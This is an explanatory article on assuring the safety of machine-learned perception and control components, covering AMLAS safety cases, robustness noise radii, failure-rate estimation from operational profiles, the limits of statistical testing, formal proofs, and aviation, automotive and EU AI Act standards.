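Sahu and colleagues built a monitor that compares pictures from three cameras and two successive moments. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as undisturbed or as one of three kinds of attack, but it had trained on those same three kinds. The test is also too small to rule out frequent false alarms. The monitor raised none in 1,780 undisturbed samples, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.17% at 95% confidence. At 20 checks per second, that could mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues propose switching to a safe backup controller after an alarm but leave that for future work.

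Engineers can limit a classifier's effects instead of monitoring it. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's control program into two parts. A large network interprets images and plain-language instructions and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings from safety sensors, such as laser distances to nearby obstacles, and chooses the robot's action.

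The small network is simple enough to verify. The large network's outputs always lie between −1 and 1, so the verifier can search for regions of sensor readings and outputs in which the small network never chooses an unsafe action. This guarantee is probabilistic, and a small part of the verified regions may still be unsafe. Outside these regions, a separate program called a shield checks each action and replaces any unsafe one. Corsi and colleagues report no safety violations with the shield in three simulated environments, and they also ran one of the control programs on a physical robot.

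If the large network misreads a picture in this design, the robot may go to the wrong room, but the small network and the shield should still keep it from hitting the wall. But both rely on the same safety sensors, so a glass door that the laser scanner misses could cause both to fail.

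## How does robustness evidence support a safety argument?

An engineer who wants approval for a system has to explain why its parts together keep the risk acceptable. This explanation is usually a safety case, which UK law requires for nuclear plants. A robustness result can support one step of the argument.

### From a harm to a noise radius

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. The first version was published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) added an example about stop signs that works from a possible harm down to a value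 of ε. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

| Step | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|
| Harm | a collision at a junction |
| Hazard | the car fails to stop at a stop sign |
| System requirement | the car misses no more than a permitted number of signs per 1,000 miles |
| Detector requirement | it detects a sign on the car's path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres |
| Model requirement | mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of weather, light and damage to the sign |
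| Noise set | pictures with added fog, up to ε = 0.5 |
| Evidence | tests and proofs up to that level of fog |

The permitted number of misses could come from a comparison with a careful human driver. Suppose the car may miss one sign every 100,000 miles and passes 50 signs every 1,000 miles. It then passes 5,000 signs for each permitted miss, so its probability of missing any one sign can be at most 1 in 5,000. If a map of known signs catches 99% of the signs that the detector misses, the detector itself may miss up to 1 in 50 signs.

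Engineers call this kind of calculation fault-tree analysis. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) combined it with a systematic search for hazards, in which a team asks what would happen if each piece of data in the system were wrong, late or missing. For an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and cables, they traced how misclassifying an object could lead to erratic steering and then a collision with the equipment. They wanted to base the acceptable risk on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found that a lack of historical data could prevent this.

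Each step down the table can lose part of the meaning of the requirement above it. If the 95% is an average over all signs, a detector that finds 19 signs in 20 and misses the other in every frame still meets the requirement. Mean average precision combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how accurately it places them. A detector that finds 90% of signs with no false alarms, and never finds the rest, can score 0.90 and still fail the 95% requirement. Paterson and colleagues recognise that one number is rarely enough and require engineers to show that the chosen threshold satisfies every requirement above it.

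The translation into ε needs the same care. Hawkins and colleagues remark that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 does little to tell a user how the network will cope with rain. Fog is easier to translate. Suppose ε is the share of fog colour mixed into each pixel. In uniform fog, the share of a sign's own light that reaches a camera at distance d is about e^(−3d/V), where V is the visibility, the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. The fog level is therefore

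ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

For a sign 80 metres away, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility drops to 100 metres, ε at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is within 23 metres of the sign. A proof up to ε = 0.5 therefore supports the 80-metre requirement only if the car stays off the road, or drives more slowly, when visibility is below 350 metres. These figures are approximate, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while a single ε applies equally to the whole scene.

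### Claims that must stand beside a proof

AMLAS always calls for robustness requirements as well as performance requirements. It defines robustness to include coping with flooded roads or a failed sensor, as well as with noise. An engineer may support each requirement with tests, proofs or both.

A proof can support a safety argument only alongside several other claims. The engineer has to justify that the formal property captures the requirement's purpose. For instance, a proof that a label is stable does not support a requirement that the label be correct. The mathematical model must also match the real network and its surroundings. Rounding errors or an unrealistic model of fog would undermine this claim, yet the 2021 guidance leaves the argument for it undeveloped. Finally, the people who verify the model must be sufficiently independent of those who built it.

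The safety argument also includes claims about the data. In the stop-sign example, the pictures come from Germany but the car will drive in the UK, so the developers have to remove pictures of signs that British roads do not use. They also find too few pictures of heavy rain and add synthetic ones. When they install the model, a lighter software library reduces the precision of its weights, so they repeat the verification on the hardware that will go into the car. After that, someone has to keep checking that the assumptions hold while the car is in use.

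*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the full AMLAS process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the process produces 34 pieces of evidence. Robustness proofs belong mainly to one of these, the verification results. The AMLAS argument also assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. York's separate guidance for complete systems, SACE, covers the system level, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* explains.

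Paterson and colleagues describe a case in which those first requirements needed revision. During deployment of a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer, users recognised a hazard that the designers had not listed. The system could correctly label a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue, which no proof about the label would have revealed.

### From local results to a failure rate

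AMLAS encourages testers to fill the verification data with difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but a classifier's accuracy on those cases is not an estimate of its accuracy in use. To estimate that, an engineer needs the operational profile, which records how often each kind of input occurs.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, proposed a way to combine the profile with local robustness results, and Dong and colleagues extended it. They divide the input space into small cells. If cell i receives a share wᵢ of all inputs, and the classifier mislabels a share λᵢ of the inputs in that cell, the overall failure rate is

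λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ

Suppose there are only three regions:

| Region | Share of use | Failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 0.00007 |
| Rain | 25% | 10⁻³ | 0.00025 |
| Fog | 5% | 10⁻¹ | 0.005 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00532 |

The classifier fails on about 5.3 inputs in 1,000, and 94% of those failures happen in fog. Making it perfect in clear weather and rain would lower the rate only to 5 in 1,000. If the car moves to a foggier region, where fog accounts for 15% of driving and clear weather for 60%, the rate rises to 15 in 1,000 without any change to the classifier.

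The result is therefore very sensitive to the estimated frequency of rare conditions. If the 5% estimate comes from 10 foggy pictures among 200, the true share could plausibly be between 2.4% and 9%, which gives a failure rate between 2.7 and 9.3 in 1,000.

Dong and colleagues estimate the profile by placing a small smooth bump on each recorded input and adding up the bumps. They divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should share one true label, then draw random inputs from each cell and count the errors. In their main example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure probability was 0.30% when every cell counted equally and 0.49% when cells were weighted by how often their inputs occur in use. The weighted figure was higher because the decision boundary ran through the part of the square where inputs were most common.

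This method needs a true label for every cell, but many cells contain no labelled example. For those cells, Dong and colleagues assume that the label the classifier gives most often is correct. A classifier that consistently mislabels a whole cell therefore gets a perfect score there. They call this assumption strong where a model has regions of very poor performance, and suggest asking people to label such cells.

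Their own results suggest that the problem is serious.

| Data | Error on test points | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points follow the operational profile, as the method assumes for its data, their error rate is a direct estimate of the failure rate, so the two columns should roughly agree. Dong and colleagues interpret the low cell averages as a sign that the models are robust. But the gap is widest where data are sparse and more cells are likely to be empty, as one would expect if the voting hides errors. Chance may explain part of the gap.

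The published margins of error also look too small. For the main example, Dong and colleagues give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper limit of 0.4899%, but their formula gives a limit of about 0.88% for that variance. The published limit would be right if 0.000004 were the standard deviation.

Other assumptions can fail too. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class, so their data don't reflect how often each class occurs in actual use. Inputs within a cell may not be evenly spread, since lighting, for example, doesn't vary uniformly. The formula for the margin of error treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify. The failure rate applies to independently drawn inputs, but successive frames from a camera resemble one another.

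For photographs, there are far too many cells to check them all. Dong and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, estimate the profile in that smaller space, and test a random selection of cells around pictures they already have. This provides little evidence about pictures unlike any in the collection.

A proof can replace sampling in a cell if it covers the whole cell, because λᵢ is then zero. Partial coverage helps surprisingly little. Suppose a verifier proves that the label is right in a box half as wide as the cell in each of six readings. The box fills (1/2)⁶, or 1/64, of the cell, so the proof alone guarantees only that λᵢ is at most 63/64. To bring that limit down to 1%, the box would have to be 99.8% as wide as the cell. (Dong and colleagues suggest setting λᵢ to the proved share itself, but it should be one minus that share.)

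### How low a failure rate can testing show?

A failure rate of 5 in 1,000 is easy to measure, but aircraft software may need a failure probability no higher than 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed why testing cannot establish such a low figure. A system that just meets the limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. They calculated that a single copy would have to run for about 1.14 million years before its first expected failure, and that 10,000 copies running at once would still take 114 years.

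Redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty. Suppose three separately written programs vote on each output, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, at least two fail together about three times in 10¹² runs, which at one run per second is a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the probability lies between 0 and about 10⁻². Testing can't establish independence at this level either, because joint failures that occur once in ten million hours would probably not appear in a century of testing. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence predicts. The reason to expect shared mistakes is even more obvious for networks that learn from the same examples.

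A classifier can process test inputs much faster than they arrive in use. If it receives ten inputs per second in use, keeping the probability of failure over ten hours below 10⁻⁹ requires a failure probability of at most 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. To support that with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure. An image network that processes five million pictures an hour would take about 25,000 years on one machine, but 10,000 machines could finish in two and a half years. It is harder to obtain 10¹⁵ pictures that represent actual use and have correct labels. A simulator can generate them, but the result then applies only to the simulated world.

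The limit is much less severe for systems that make few decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that quantifying reliability is still worthwhile where possible, because engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

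Proof avoids the sampling limit, but only for the inputs it covers. In the three-region example, proofs for clear weather and rain leave the failure rate at 5 in 1,000. To reach 10⁻⁹ per input, the classifier would have to either almost never receive inputs from the unproved region or be prevented from answering there. Grese and Pasareanu suggest giving a controller the verified regions in a searchable form, so that it can estimate how reliable each prediction is. If the classifier abstained in all fog, its rate of wrong labels would fall to 0.32 in 1,000, but the car would have to operate without labels 5% of the time.

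### What official texts ask for

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the international standard that deals most directly with robustness proofs. It explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. An engineer can use it to organise a proof, but must still choose ε based on the application.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses the risk that errors or insufficient performance in an AI component make a whole road vehicle behave unsafely. Like AMLAS, it therefore starts from the safety of the whole system, here the vehicle, and robustness matters because of how failures would affect that vehicle. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

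Aviation authorities have moved more slowly towards a final standard. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with guidance for machine learning that assists people. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this as the agency's first usable guidance for such systems. A second edition in 2024 extended it to systems that work in a team with people. It asks developers to verify that a trained model is both stable under small disturbances and able to cope with adverse conditions. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

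EASA also studied formal methods with Collins Aerospace in the 2023 report *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The main example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. Its inputs, like those of the collision-avoidance networks for aircraft, have known physical meanings, which makes it easier to write requirements that a verifier can check.

A joint committee of SAE International and the European body EUROCAE has worked since 2019 on a standard, called both ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft equipment that uses machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target publication date, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June,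 still listed ED-324 as under development.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their surroundings. The article sets no noise radius, test or failure rate, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend heavily on technical standards and the intended use.

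Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026. Amendments that had come into force by late July moved that date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The new dates cover Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 15, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves it to the rules of those sectors to take its requirements into account.

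### Can a proof cover the whole system?

In all these frameworks, a proof about a classifier is one piece of evidence among many. Some researchers want safety arguments to rely much more on proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to prove that an AI system's effects on the world stay acceptable. Their coauthors include Clark Barrett, who helped develop the verifier Reluplex, and Sanjit Seshia, who has written on formal specifications for neural networks.

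The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. A robustness check has the same structure on a much smaller scale. The noise set describes what can happen to an input, and the specification is that the label must not change. Closed-loop proofs for vehicle controllers go further because they include the machine's motion.

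In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs give guarantees about symbols, and that these guarantees don't carry over to the threats people care most about because the physical world is too complex to model and its current state is too hard to measure. Nobody has equations that predict how a crowd will react to a false alarm or how a patient's body will respond to a new drug.

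Dalrymple and colleagues do not need a model that predicts everything exactly, however. A model can allow for a range of possibilities, or assign them probabilities, and the proof can then give a limit on the risk. Take the cart that a controller keeps within 1 metre of the centre of its lane, although its estimate of the distance can be wrong by 0.4 metres. If wind can also push it sideways by up to w metres at each step, its new distance from the centre is at most

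½|e| + 0.2 + w

A cart that starts anywhere in the 1-metre band stays there as long as w is no more than 0.3. The proof only requires that no gust moves the cart farther than that, so nobody has to predict the wind.

The remaining claim about the wind is empirical, so a proof cannot establish it. If the safety case needs gusts above the limit to be rarer than one in a billion steps, measuring their frequency directly presents the same difficulty that Butler and Finelli found for software. Engineers can sometimes rely on physics instead, or put the cart indoors. A more cautious model that allows for stronger gusts may leave no controller that can pass.

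Writing the specification is a separate problem. Some requirements are easy to write down, such as "stay within 1 metre of the centre" or a minimum distance between two aircraft. Harm from an AI system that gives medical advice is harder to define mathematically, because the definition would have to settle which risks a patient may reasonably accept. The proof would not cover any harm the definition leaves out, even with more computing power or a better verifier.

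Dickson's doubts are therefore most convincing for systems that act on people in open surroundings, and least convincing for machines with few moving parts in places that engineers control. A camera-guided aircraft on a taxiway falls between the two. Engineers can model its motion well and state precisely where it must not go, but they still lack a reliable mathematical model of the images its camera will produce in every kind of weather.
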